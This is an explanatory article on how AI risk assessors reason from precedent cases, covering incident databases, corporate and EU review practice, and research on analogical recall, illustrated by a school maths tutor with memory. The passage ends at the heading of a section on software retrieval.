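# Reasoning from precedent cases in AI risk assessment

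## Past cases as evidence about a new AI deployment

Reasoning from precedent cases in AI risk assessment means judging a planned use of an AI system by comparing it with earlier uses. Risk officers at banks, reviewers at software companies and officials at regulators often have to assess a deployment before it begins. They rely partly on tests and expert opinion, and partly on what happened, or what somebody decided, when a similar system went into use elsewhere. Doctors, judges and accident investigators have long worked this way, and the practice in AI borrows from all of them.

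A *case* is a record of a past deployment that covers what the system did, where people used it, and what followed or what a reviewer decided. The *target* is the new deployment being assessed. A *case library* is a searchable collection of cases. *Retrieval* is finding a case, in memory or in a library, and *mapping* is working out which parts of the case correspond to which parts of the target. A case becomes a *precedent* when an assessor uses it as a reason for a conclusion about the target.

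An assessor can draw two kinds of conclusion from a past case. A *warning from precedent* is the conclusion that a harm seen in the past case could occur in the new deployment. A *clearance from precedent* is the conclusion that the new deployment is acceptable because a similar one won approval or has no recorded harm. Both rest on a resemblance to a past case, but clearance needs much stronger support.

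Suppose a company plans to sell secondary schools a maths tutor, built on a large language model, that remembers past conversations. If a pupil struggles with fractions in October, the tutor gives her more practice on them in January. It also retains anything else she typed, such as that she dreads her teacher or that her parents are separating. The product resembles other tutoring software, companion chatbots and video recommenders for children, each in different respects.

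### Who keeps the cases

Public incident databases collect reports of AI systems that went wrong. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, presented the AI Incident Database as a way to find out what can go wrong when someone deploys a particular system. He modelled it on the accident records of commercial aviation and the numbered public list of software security flaws. The database began at the Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and non-profits, and later moved to a separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. It started with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, often with several reports under one incident number. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, grew out of a list that the consultant Charlie Pownall kept. It includes controversies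 as well as incidents, so an entry does not always involve an established harm.

McGregor sketched how people would use his database. A product manager specifying a recommender system for children would find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and would write requirements to prevent a repeat. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation would search for "translate" and learn that a user was arrested after the post "good morning" was translated as "attack them". These examples describe intended use and don't show how much assessors gain from such a search. McGregor also noted that air accidents share a well-defined operating context, while people can apply AI systems in any context. The assessor of the maths tutor therefore has to decide first which incidents are comparable, whereas an investigator of a cockpit fire already knows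 roughly which other cockpit fires to look up.

Companies that review their own AI projects also build up a record of precedents, mainly their own past decisions. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, likens the company's analysis of a project to a case law process. Reviewers weigh the scale and scope of possible benefits and harms, apply precedents, and consult internal experts about issues such as privacy and security. They then decide whether Google should pursue the application. If the matter might affect several products, a council of senior executives decides instead. Either decision can become a new precedent. The summary is undated, and Google rewrote its AI Principles in February 2025, dropping the list of applications it had promised not to pursue. The summary is therefore better evidence of how Google's reviewers have worked than of how they work in 2026.

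Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training unit, describes more of the procedure. Employees report any "sensitive use", which means a system that might deny someone a consequential service such as education or credit, create a significant risk of physical or psychological harm, or infringe human rights. The unit counts "almost any scenario involving children" as a risk of harm, so the maths tutor would qualify. A local reviewer then gathers the facts and checks past cases for guidance on a similar scenario. If there is none, or if the case needs more expertise, the reviewer takes it to a working group of specialists. A match with a past case can therefore spare a project further scrutiny, which saves time but is a weakness in the process when the match is poor.

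Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses from July 2025 to June 2026. Over 30% of them concerned agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the reviews. No reviewer can remember that many cases for long, so finding a relevant one will come to depend on how somebody described and filed it. Microsoft also refined its policies during that year for systems that retain "memory" about their users. An approval of a chatbot with memory from before the change would rest on the earlier policy, and a reviewer of the maths tutor would need to know that.

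The remaining kind of library is the official list of example uses, kept by regulators. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(5) told the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. The Commission missed that date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to its help-desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, it took comments until 23 July, ahead of formal adoption. The examples come from that draft, and the adopted text may differ. There is some time to settle the text, because the rules for high-risk uses in fields such as education and employment apply only from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated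 in October 2026.

Under this draft, the European Commission would classify only some tutoring software as high-risk. An intelligent tutoring system that gives students personalised feedback as they learn would not be high-risk. A personalised learning assistant would be if it also writes a report with grades at the end of each unit and teachers draw on that report when they decide students' marks for the period. The two products could run on identical software and differ only in how their output is used. The draft also treats as high-risk a system that determines the right "level of course, programme, or training module" for a student to follow next, but not an adaptive system that adjusts the difficulty of course materials. A maths tutoring system that decides when a pupil may move from one algebra module to the next resembles both, so its maker could find an example to support either classification.

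Official examples also differ from the other libraries in content. An incident report describes something that happened, and a company record describes a project that somebody proposed and somebody else ruled on. The Commission's examples describe and classify types of system, which may never have been built, and include no outcomes.

### The cycle of case-based reasoning

The standard account of reasoning from an old case to a new answer comes from artificial intelligence. In *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described programs that solve a problem by adapting the solution to an earlier one, in a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

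For the maths tutor, the cycle might run as follows. The assessor searches a library and *retrieves* a case in which teenagers came to rely on a companion chatbot for emotional support. She *reuses* the case by mapping it onto the target. The chatbot's users correspond to the pupils, its stored chat history to the tutor's memory, and the lack of any adult in the conversation corresponds to a teacher who never reads the logs. She provisionally concludes that pupils may start to confide in the tutor. She then *revises* this conclusion by testing it. If the company tells her that the tutor steers pupils back to mathematics when they raise personal matters, she tries this herself and may find that it does so on the first attempt but discusses the personal matter on the fifth. Finally, she *retains* the result by adding the tutor and what she learned about it to the library for later assessors.

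The revise step is difficult to carry out in AI risk assessment. In the systems Aamodt and Plaza had in mind, revision means trying the proposed solution in the real world or before an expert, and repairing it if it fails, so the stored case has been tested to some extent. An AI assessor usually has to decide before launch. The results may emerge months later, in support requests or news reports, and unless someone links them to the original review, the library will contain the decision and its reasons but not the outcome. Google's summary describes this kind of retention, in which the decision can become the precedent. Reviewers who rely on such a library can stay consistent with one another for years while learning rather little about harm.

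### Warning from precedent

Written out in full, the argument for a warning has four premises:

1. The past deployment had features F.
2. Those features led to harm H.
3. The target has features F.
4. No difference between the two deployments blocks H.

The conclusion is that H may occur in the target.

One of McGregor's examples applies the argument to two very different products. In Incident 36 in his database, a woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. McGregor suggests that an engineer building a self-driving car should learn from it. Here F is an image recognition system that mistakes a picture of a person for a real person, with no later check to catch the mistake, and H is that the system acts on somebody who is not there. The car has F if it relies on the same sort of image recognition. A car that also measures depth with a laser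 scanner would register the side of the bus as flat, and that difference, which bears on the fourth premise, might prevent the harm.

A jaywalking camera and a car have little *surface similarity*, which is likeness in topic, setting, users or product type. The warning is based on their *structural similarity*, which is likeness in the relations that produce the outcome (what depends on what, and which check is missing).

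The argument depends most on its second premise, which is easy to skip. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse explained why in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She distinguished horizontal relations, which are likenesses between the two things compared, from vertical relations, which connect the properties of one thing. Premises 1 and 3 together state the horizontal relation that both deployments have F, and premise 2 states the vertical relation that F produced H in the past deployment. Hesse held that an analogy supports a prediction only if the vertical relations are causal in some scientifically acceptable sense, and only if the known differences don't affect the essential properties. A long list of likenesses is therefore not enough by itself. For example, the companion chatbot and the maths tutor both have a friendly name and a blue icon, but these likenesses don't help predict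 whether the new deployment will produce H.

Hesse also sorted the properties into three groups. Properties that the two things share form the positive analogy, those on which they are known to differ form the negative analogy, and those that nobody has yet compared form the neutral analogy. The chatbot and the tutor both store conversations and have teenage users, so these properties belong to the positive analogy. Their stated purposes differ, so purpose belongs to the negative analogy. Whether pupils will use the tutor alone late at night belongs to the neutral analogy until someone finds out.

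Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), made the test stricter. The reasoner must first state the connection in the source case, which Bartha calls the prior association. The reasoner must then show a potential for generalisation, meaning that there is some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case and that there is no critical difference between the two cases. A factor is critical if it plays a part in the prior association. In a case of harm, critical factors can include missing safeguards as well as features that were present. Other differences can be ignored. An assessor therefore cannot tell which differences matter until she has said what caused the harm.

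Drawing a lesson from a past case is harder when people dispute its cause, as they often do. Incident 3 in McGregor's database, for example, groups 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. One reason he gives for keeping multiple reports is that people disagree about incidents, in this case about how far technology and human factors each contributed. The lesson depends on the cause. If software that acted on a single faulty sensor caused the crashes, they are evidence of the risk from systems that act on one unchecked input, and are loosely relevant to an AI maths tutor that lowers a pupil's level after misreading one answer. If the cause was that pilots did not know what the software would do, the crashes are evidence of the risk from automatic functions that the people in charge have never heard of, such as a tutor that keeps every conversation without the school realising. If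 both contributed, the incident supports both lessons, though neither as firmly as a case with an agreed cause would.

Several kinds of evidence can support the second premise. An investigation may have traced the steps from the feature to the harm, the operator may have removed the feature and seen the harm stop, or several otherwise dissimilar deployments may have shared both the feature and the harm. A press report that a system had the feature and that the harm followed provides none of this evidence, though it may be reason enough to look for it.

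An argument that passes Bartha's test establishes only that a hypothesis is plausible enough to take seriously, not that it is probable. To say how likely H is, an assessor needs its *base rate*, the frequency of the harm among all deployments of a kind, including those where nothing went wrong. She also needs a *reference class*, the group of past cases that she chooses as comparable. McGregor hoped that researchers could use the database to track how incidents change over time, and reported that a search for "policing" returned 14 distinct incidents. To calculate a base rate from those incidents, an assessor would also need the number of AI deployments in policing over the same period, which has to come from outside the database.

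### Clearance from precedent

The argument for clearance also has four premises, and they look almost the same:

1. The past deployment had features G.
2. A reviewer accepted it, or no library records a harm from it.
3. The target has features G.
4. No difference between the two deployments adds a way of causing harm.

The conclusion is that the target is acceptable.

A warning based on a past case holds if the assessor shows that the new deployment could cause harm through one of the same causal routes, however much the two deployments differ otherwise. Concluding that the new deployment is safe requires more, because it has to match the past case in every respect that could cause harm, including respects nobody has thought of. A difference in just one of these respects may be enough to hurt someone.

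Some invented numbers illustrate the gap. Suppose the maths tutor could harm pupils in 20 separate ways, and for each one the assessor is 95% confident that the tutor is as safe as an earlier tutor without memory. If those judgements are independent, her confidence that all 20 hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To justify a warning, she needs only one route to harm, and 95% confidence in it would be ample. Real judgements are rarely independent, and a common design can make many of them true together, so the true figure could be much higher than 36%. But the list of 20 is itself a guess, and any missing route would lower the figure.

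The properties an assessor has not compared, which Hesse calls the neutral analogy, leave gaps in an argument for clearing a deployment, whereas in a warning they are things to investigate later. The tutor's memory is the obvious example. An earlier tutor that forgot each session when it closed provides no evidence either way about what happens when a tutor accumulates what pupils confide in it over a school year.

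Clearing a deployment also depends on having complete records, while warning about one does not. A single well-documented harm supports a warning even if the library has missed a hundred others. The absence of recorded harm is strong evidence only if a harm would probably have reached the library, and incident databases have large gaps. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that an earlier AI tutor harmed some of its pupils, then searches a library and finds no record of harm. If such a harm had a 95% chance of being recorded there, her estimate should fall to about 1%. If the chance was 10%, it should fall only to about 18%.

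The second premise has a different weakness when it rests on a past approval instead of a search that found nothing. An approval is a forecast based on the information and policies of the time. It may have carried conditions that the new deployment does not meet. Unless someone monitored the approved deployment afterwards, the approval does not show that the forecast was right.

An organisation that handles more than 450 sensitive cases a year cannot assess each one from scratch. A past case can be good support for clearing a new deployment if the system, its users and its setting have barely changed and someone has watched the earlier deployment closely. Warnings based on past cases can also be mistaken. A school that drops a helpful AI tutor because of a loose comparison with a companion chatbot harms its pupils. But a mistaken warning normally leads to more inquiry, during which someone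 may discover the mistake, while a mistaken clearance tends to end the inquiry.

### Evidence and authority

A past case can serve as evidence about what will happen or as authority on what is allowed. A judge may follow a higher court's ruling that she thinks is mistaken, because the ruling binds her even if it is wrong. But nobody has a comparable reason to keep believing that a system is harmless after learning that the original finding was wrong.

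Incident databases provide evidence but carry no authority, because nobody has ruled on the incidents they record. A risk officer who finds the "attack them" translation learns of a danger but is still free to launch. In McGregor's account, the officer learns that no technical fix could then prevent such errors and turns to precautions such as clearly labeling machine-translated text. Entries still put some pressure on companies and assessors. McGregor hoped that once people had listed and shared bad outcomes, companies could no longer proceed without knowing about them, and an assessor who ignores a well-known incident will have to explain why if it happens again.

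Official lists of examples carry some authority, but the European Commission claims little for its draft guidelines. It states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The examples show only whether a system counts as high-risk under Article 6. A high-risk label imposes requirements on a system but does not forbid it. The Commission adds that listing a system as an example does not make its use lawful, because other legislation still applies.

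A company's records of past cases can show both what reviewers expected a system to do and what the company was willing to permit. A Microsoft reviewer who follows earlier guidance on a similar system treats like projects alike and makes decisions more predictable for product teams. These are advantages even if the earlier expectation was wrong. The reviewer can also decline to follow the guidance because the new case differs in a way that matters, which lawyers call *distinguishing*. In an example from Microsoft's training unit, specialists gave different answers to several uses of facial recognition proposed by the same police customer.

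The maker of the maths tutor could easily confuse the roles. It could read in the Commission's draft that tutoring systems which only give feedback are not high-risk, and conclude that the tutor escapes the duties for high-risk systems so long as no teacher uses its output for grades and it does not decide pupils' levels. That is a sound use of the draft as authority, but the maker would be wrong to go on to tell schools that the tutor is safe. The test for the high-risk category depends on what the tutor's output is for, not on whether the tutor remembers what pupils confide. Memory could matter at a later stage. A system within a listed high-risk use can claim an exemption for, say, a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people, and a store of each pupil's past conversations looks like good material for a profile. To find out whether pupils will confide in the tutor, and who might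 later read what they wrote, the maker would have to look at deployments that real pupils have used.

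## Surface and structural similarity in human judgement

An assessor looking for past deployments like the maths tutor will probably start with the ones she remembers. Even when she searches a library, what she remembers will influence what she types. Since around 1980, psychologists have studied which earlier cases people recall and which they consider good matches once they see them. These are often different cases. Cases that look like the new situation usually come to mind most easily, but people who have two cases in front of them judge the match mostly by whether events are connected in the same way.

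### Structure-mapping theory

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory in 1983 to explain how people match two situations. It divides what a person knows about a situation into objects, attributes and relations. An object is a thing or a person, such as a hawk. An attribute describes one object (the hawk is old). A relation connects objects (the hunter shoots at the hawk), and a higher-order relation connects other relations, as when one event causes another. Two situations are analogous if their relations correspond, whether or not their objects look alike. In her encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025), Gentner reports general agreement that people map situations in roughly this way.

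In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) used pairs of short stories that illustrate the process. In one story, a hunter shoots at Karla, an old hawk, but his crude arrows have no feathers and he misses. Karla realises he wants her feathers and offers him a few. He is so grateful that he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In the other, a warlike country called Gagrach attacks Zerdia, a small country that makes the world's smartest computer.

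| Karla's story | Zerdia's story | What corresponds |
|---|---|---|
| Karla | Zerdia | Objects |
| The hunter | Gagrach | Objects |
| Feathers | Computers | Objects |
| Arrows | Missiles | Objects |
| The hunter shoots at Karla and misses | Gagrach attacks Zerdia and fails | Relations |
| Karla realises that he wants her feathers | Zerdia realises that Gagrach wants its computers | Relations |
| Karla offers him some feathers | Zerdia offers to sell Gagrach some computers | Relations |
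| The hunter promises not to shoot at hawks | Gagrach promises not to attack Zerdia | Relations |
| The offer brings about the promise | The offer brings about the promise | Higher-order relations |

A reader who maps one story onto the other starts from similar relations, such as the two attacks, and uses them to work out which objects correspond. The hunter attacks in one story and Gagrach attacks in the other, so the hunter corresponds to Gagrach and must do so throughout the mapping. Karla's age and the oak tree she lives in have no counterparts and don't need any. When several mappings are possible, people prefer the one that preserves a connected system of relations, here the chain from the failed attack to the offer and the promise, over one that preserves separate similarities. Gentner calls this preference *systematicity*. A computer program, the structure-mapping engine, carries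 out the same process, and Gentner and Forbus (2025) present it as a simulation of how people make these matches.

The finished mapping can also suggest new inferences. Karla's story ends with the hunter going off to shoot deer. Zerdia's story has no such ending, but the mapping suggests that Gagrach will attack some other country. This is only a candidate inference, which the reader still has to check against what else she knows about Gagrach. Mapping also draws attention to differences between things that play the same part. For example, Karla gives her feathers away while Zerdia sells its computers, so a reader might wonder whether a sale would create as much goodwill as a gift.

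Gentner and colleagues also wrote a story with almost the same characters and events as Karla's but a different plot. An eagle gives a sportsman some of her tail feathers in return for his promise never to attack eagles. He later shoots her anyway, and as she falls she sees her feathers on the bolt. The gift that brought peace in Karla's story has armed the eagle's attacker. An adviser who told the eagle that the gift was safe because it had worked for Karla, a hawk, would be making a clearance from precedent on surface similarity alone.

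### Failing to think of a known case

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that together they destroy it without harming the healthy tissue.

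Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they have mines that only a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once. The story contains the solution to the medical problem, but in a military setting.

About 10% of students found the solution without any story. Of those who had read about the general, about 30% found it before any hint, and about 75% had found it once the experimenters told them the story might help. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, give these as typical figures from this line of research, and infer that only about 20% of students thought of the story and used it unprompted. The hint did not explain how the story was relevant, so the students who found the solution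 only after the hint must have remembered the story well enough to use it, and most of the failure was in retrieval.

Retrieving the story was only part of the difficulty, since a quarter of the students failed even with the hint. Gick and Holyoak pointed out that the two situations don't correspond perfectly. The attacking army corresponds to the rays, but the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would themselves damage healthy tissue. The story also describes the roads to the fortress, while the puzzle doesn't mention that there are several paths to the tumour.

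The 30% figure may overstate how well people remember, because the students read the story shortly before the puzzle and could guess that the experimenters had a reason for showing them both. Olguín, Tavernini and colleagues report in *Retrieving a Distant Analog From Memory in Daily Life is Very Unlikely* that when other researchers added a delay and a change of setting, barely more than 10% used the general's solution, no higher a rate than among people who had never read the story. An AI assessor is in a similar position if she read an incident report last spring and reviews the maths tutor in the autumn. A company that trains its reviewers on past incidents can't assume that they will think of the right one when they need it.

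### What brings a case to mind

To find out what does prompt retrieval, Gentner and colleagues varied what pairs of stories had in common. In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 stories like Karla's, mixed with 12 unrelated ones. A week later they read 20 new stories, each resembling one of the originals in a particular way, and wrote down any original that came to mind. Other students rated each pair of stories from 1 to 5 for similarity and for soundness, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other.

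| What the new story shared with the original | Example | Originals recalled | Soundness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events, characters and plot | An eagle survives an attack, gives feathers and receives a promise | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Events and plot | Zerdia survives an attack, offers computers and receives a promise | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Events and characters | An eagle gives feathers, and a bolt carrying them kills her | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
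| Events only | Zerdia sells a computer, and missiles guided by its computers defeat it | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Similar characters raised recall from 9% to 53% when the plots differed and from 12% to 56% when they matched. A matching plot added only three percentage points in each comparison, which could easily be chance. Soundness, by contrast, depended a great deal on plot and hardly at all on characters. Across the 80 pairs of stories, the correlation between soundness and recall was practically zero (0.008), so the students were no more likely to recall the matches that students considered most useful.

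Plot had some effect on recall in the first experiment, with 30 students. Stories with matching events and characters prompted recall 78% of the time, those with matching events and plot 44%, and those with only matching events 25%. In the third experiment, stories that shared characters but almost nothing else prompted more recall (17%) than stories that shared events and plot (7%). In a fourth experiment, students who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by their relational structure, which ruled out the possibility that students had never taken in the plots.

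One explanation is that comparing the causal structure of a new situation with that of everything in memory would take too long. Gentner and colleagues therefore proposed a two-stage model called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen", in which a quick search finds memories with similar content and a slower process then compares their structure with that of the new situation. A structurally similar case that the quick search misses never reaches the second stage. Software that ranks cases by a similarity score can have the same weakness.

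Holyoak and Koh found that structure played a larger role in retrieval. They gave 63 students a story about a broken light bulb in a physics laboratory, then some unrelated reasoning problems, then the tumour puzzle. In every version of the story, technicians repair the bulb by aiming several weak beams at the filament from different directions. Some students read about lasers, which resemble X-rays, and others about ultrasound, which resembles them less. The reason for using weak beams also varied. In some versions a strong beam would break the glass, much as strong rays would damage tissue, and in others no machine could produce a strong beam.

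Before any hint, 69% of students solved the puzzle if their story had lasers and fragile glass, and 13% if it had ultrasound and weak machines. The surface difference (laser or ultrasound) and the structural difference (fragile glass or weak machines) had about equal effects. The puzzle was solved by 51% of students after a laser story and 26% after an ultrasound story, and by 54% after a fragile-glass story and 23% after a weak-machine story. When the experimenters then pointed to the story, the surface effect almost vanished (68% against 64%), but the structural effect remained (78% against 54%).

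Holyoak and Koh counted a feature as structural if it affected whether the goal could be reached. Gentner's definition depends instead on whether the feature is a relation or an attribute. Holyoak and Koh's definition suits risk assessment better. If an AI tutor's friendly name leads pupils to confide in it, the name is part of how the harm comes about, even though it is an attribute in Gentner's terms.

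These results suggest that an assessor of the maths tutor will think of earlier tutoring software before the companion chatbot. That order is often right, because surface and structural similarity tend to occur together in ordinary life. As Olguín and colleagues remark, one bank robbery is a better guide to another bank robbery than to the theft of a car. Other tutors are probably the best source of warnings about wrong answers or badly judged difficulty. But if they had no memory, they provide no evidence about its effects, and an assessor who thinks of them first may still be tempted to clear the maths tutor because it looks so much like them.

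### Surface cues in foreign policy

Irrelevant similarities can affect people's advice on serious questions, as well as which story they recall when nothing is at stake. In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked political science students how the United States should respond to a hypothetical crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. All the students read the same relevant facts, but some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, and others read one with reminders of Vietnam, such as a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during that war.

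The students whose version recalled the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention. Yet they did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did, which suggests they were unaware of the influence. Holyoak and Koh cite the experiment as evidence that superficial cues affect which analogies people retrieve. For an AI assessor, a product's name or the company behind it could be the same kind of cue as the name of the briefing room.

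*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines how American officials chose to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Officials compared Vietnam with the Munich agreement of 1938, the Korean War, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong argued that these comparisons helped form the decisions and were not just used to sell them to the public. The Korean War was especially influential. It suggested that the United States could stop a communist advance by force, but also that too much force might bring China into the war, as it had in 1950. Khong thinks this helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over heavier bombing.

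George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that Vietnam differed from Korea in important ways. South Korea, for instance, had a more stable government and had faced an open invasion across a border. He thought the French experience was a better guide, but he failed to persuade his colleagues. Khong drew on the psychology of analogy to explain why officials chose cases with a strong surface resemblance and held on to them under criticism. This historical evidence can't show what Johnson would have decided if nobody had mentioned Korea. Gilovich could vary the cues and keep everything else the same, but his students were not responsible for a war, so the two studies are more convincing together than either would be alone.

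### Experts and novices

People who know a field well are better at seeing past surface similarities. In a 1981 study, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physics students to sort textbook problems into groups. Beginners grouped problems by the kind of object involved, such as a spring or an inclined plane. Advanced doctoral students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy, even if one problem had a spring and the other a slope. Holyoak and Koh concluded that experts should be better at retrieving analogies from other fields, because they search using the features that matter.

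Expertise seems to help more with rejecting bad matches than with avoiding them. Gentner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Laura Novick gave expert and novice mathematicians some problems to study and then a new one to solve. Both groups often thought first of an earlier problem that only looked similar, but the experts were quicker to discard it. Novices can struggle even when they have both problems in front of them. In a study by Stephen Reed, students sometimes rated a problem that merely looked similar as more useful than one with the same solution. Students' good judgement about the hawk and country stories may therefore depend on how easy those stories are to understand.

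An assessor of the maths tutor needs more than one kind of expertise. A teacher may see at once that a pupil with nobody else to talk to could confide in anything that answers kindly. An engineer may see that the tutor's memory works like a customer-service log that once exposed private messages. But each might accept a poor comparison in the other's field.

### The dispute over surface retrieval

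Some researchers doubt that recall depends on surface similarity as much as the story experiments imply. Many scientists have made progress through distant analogies, and Goldwater et al. (2021) describe the conflict between this historical record and the laboratory evidence. However, the record is selective, because historians write about the analogies that succeeded and nobody can count the useful ones that people missed.

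The psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided this problem by sitting in on the meetings of molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s. The scientists often used analogies, mostly to other experiments and organisms within biology and rarely to anything outside it. His observations show that analogy is common in expert work, but they challenge the surface account less than they first appear to. An experiment he published with Isabelle Blanchette in 2000 challenges it more strongly. They asked people to invent analogies that would persuade others about a government deficit, and most of the analogies came from outside politics and economics.

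People in that experiment could have made up their analogies on the spot without retrieving anything. To avoid this problem, Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino used films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue for a course of action in a situation analogous to one in a film. Gentner recounts that 70% retrieved and used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not.

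Raynal, Clément and Sander (2018), in *Structural similarity superiority in a free-recall reminding paradigm*, argued that the traditional experiments had used unfamiliar material. Everyday situations often fit a familiar category, such as making an excuse or putting something off. Each participant received a short description, for example of someone who kept postponing a trip to buy a light bulb, and reported any memories it brought to mind. Of the 312 memories, 46.1% shared only the structure of the description, 27.6% shared only its surface, 11.9% shared both and the rest shared neither. One participant remembered delaying a university registration for months, which matches the light bulb description in structure but not in surface.

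In *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020) ran three experiments with stories they had written themselves. Structural similarity again prompted recall better than surface similarity. They also criticised the materials Gentner and colleagues had used. The story of the eagle and her feathers shares much of its plot with Karla's story until the ending, so structural similarity might partly explain why it prompted recall.

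Trench and Minervino replied with two sets of experiments. In the first, reported in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches* (2020), Trench, Tavernini and colleagues accepted this criticism and wrote new surface matches with no shared plot. But they also objected that Raynal and colleagues' surface matches were weak competitors, because they shared only a few objects with the new story and none of its events. When the surface match shared both objects and events, students retrieved it 96% of the time, against 53% for the structural match. With more distant structural matches, the rates were 97% and 28%. When the surface match shared only objects, neither kind had a clear advantage.

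These experiments also showed that a strong surface match can make people less likely to recall a structural one. Students retrieved the more distant structural matches 71% of the time when the competing stories shared only objects with the new story, but 28% of the time when they shared events as well. An assessor who has just read a dozen reports on tutoring software may therefore be less likely to think of the companion chatbot.

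The second reply concerned the everyday memories. Olguín and colleagues pointed out that people have made many excuses, but very few involving a photographer and a pair of glasses. Distant memories might outnumber close ones in the results simply because there are more of them to retrieve. The researchers addressed this base-rate problem by first finding out what their participants remembered. In one session, participants described an episode from their own lives, such as arriving late for a train or a doctor's appointment. A week later, a different experimenter told them about a friend who was late for a plane and asked for a similar experience. Participants mentioned the earlier episode 72.9% of the time if it came from the same area of life as the new one and 12.5% if it did not. With more complex episodes, in which one event caused another, the figures were 27.3% and 4.6%.

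The two groups' results conflict less than their papers' titles suggest, and both could be right. Olguín and colleagues compared cases that share structure and surface with cases that share only structure, and found that surface similarity adds a great deal. Raynal and colleagues mainly asked whether structure alone beats surface alone. That second question is still disputed, and the answer seems to depend on how much the surface match shares with the new situation and on whether people have a familiar category for it.

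Raynal and Sander have since reviewed about a hundred studies and concluded, according to Neuroscience News' *Memory Chooses Meaning Over Surface Similarities*, that structure guides memory when a familiar category is available and surface does so otherwise. It is premature to call this the end of the debate, as a university press release included in the article does. Olguín and colleagues' participants rarely retrieved a distant case, even though they had a familiar category and the experimenter named it. *Retrieval of Analogous Events Belonging to the Same Schema-Governed Category* supports a compromise. In its experiments, people favoured events from the same category as the new one, especially those that resembled it on the dimensions most important to the category.

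If categories do help, AI assessors will probably do better with some harms than with others. "Data breach" and "biased hiring" are familiar enough categories that assessors can use them to connect incidents in very different products. There is no equally familiar name for what happens when a person confides in a tool because it remembers her and someone else later reads the record.

### Comparing two cases

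People retrieve structurally similar cases more often if they first compare two examples of the structure. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Reviving Inert Knowledge* with 124 management consultants, who averaged about 15 years of work experience. All of them read accounts of two negotiations that ended in a contingent contract, an agreement whose terms depend on the outcome of a future event. Half described what the two negotiations had in common, and the other half described each one separately. Everyone then tried to recall an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience.

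Of the 64 consultants who compared the cases, 35 recalled an example with all the elements of a contingent contract, against 21 of the 60 who did not compare them. Comparison also helped them use the idea. In a later practice negotiation, 59% of the pairs who had compared the cases agreed on a contingent contract, against 33% of the other pairs. Many of the consultants who did not recall an example probably knew one, because consulting firms sometimes charge a low basic fee plus a bonus that depends on results, but they had not thought of this as the same kind of agreement.

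The effect appeared again with 36 accounting students. Of the 19 who compared cases, 14 recalled a full example, as did 5 of the 17 who did not compare them. A third experiment, with 50 business students, added a group who read only one case. The examples students recalled were scored from 0 to 2. The average was 0.50 both for this group and for students who read two cases separately, and 1.08 for students who compared two cases. Reading a second case did not help unless students compared the two, and they seldom did so without instructions. Only 17% of the consultants in the separate group made any link between the two negotiations, even though they were on consecutive pages.

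Some participants might have invented examples to fit the principle. The researchers checked some of the sources and found that verified examples matched the principle more often than unverified ones, the opposite of what would be expected if participants had invented examples to fit. In two further experiments, the researchers supplied the earlier cases themselves, and comparison again improved retrieval.

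Gentner and colleagues explain that comparing two cases helps because the details they don't share drop out, leaving a short description of the relations that matches other cases more easily than either original does. An AI risk assessor could try this with two incidents from McGregor's database, the arrest over a mistranslated post and the public shaming of a woman whose picture was on a bus. One involves a social network and the other a traffic camera, but in both an authority acted against somebody because a machine had misread something, and nobody checked the original first. Using that description, the assessor of the maths tutor might ask whether a school would move a pupil to a lower class on the tutor's estimate without looking at her work.

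The method still requires somebody to find two suitable cases, which the experimenters did for their participants. It also left 19 of the 64 consultants without an example that contained any part of the principle. Labelling cases may take less effort. Jamrozik and Gentner (2020) found that people were more likely to retrieve structurally similar cases when the cases were labelled with the relation they shared, but labels for their subject area did not reliably help. Filing the two incidents in a case library under "unchecked output" as well as "translation" and "policing" would give an assessor of school software some chance of finding them.

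## How software finds similar cases

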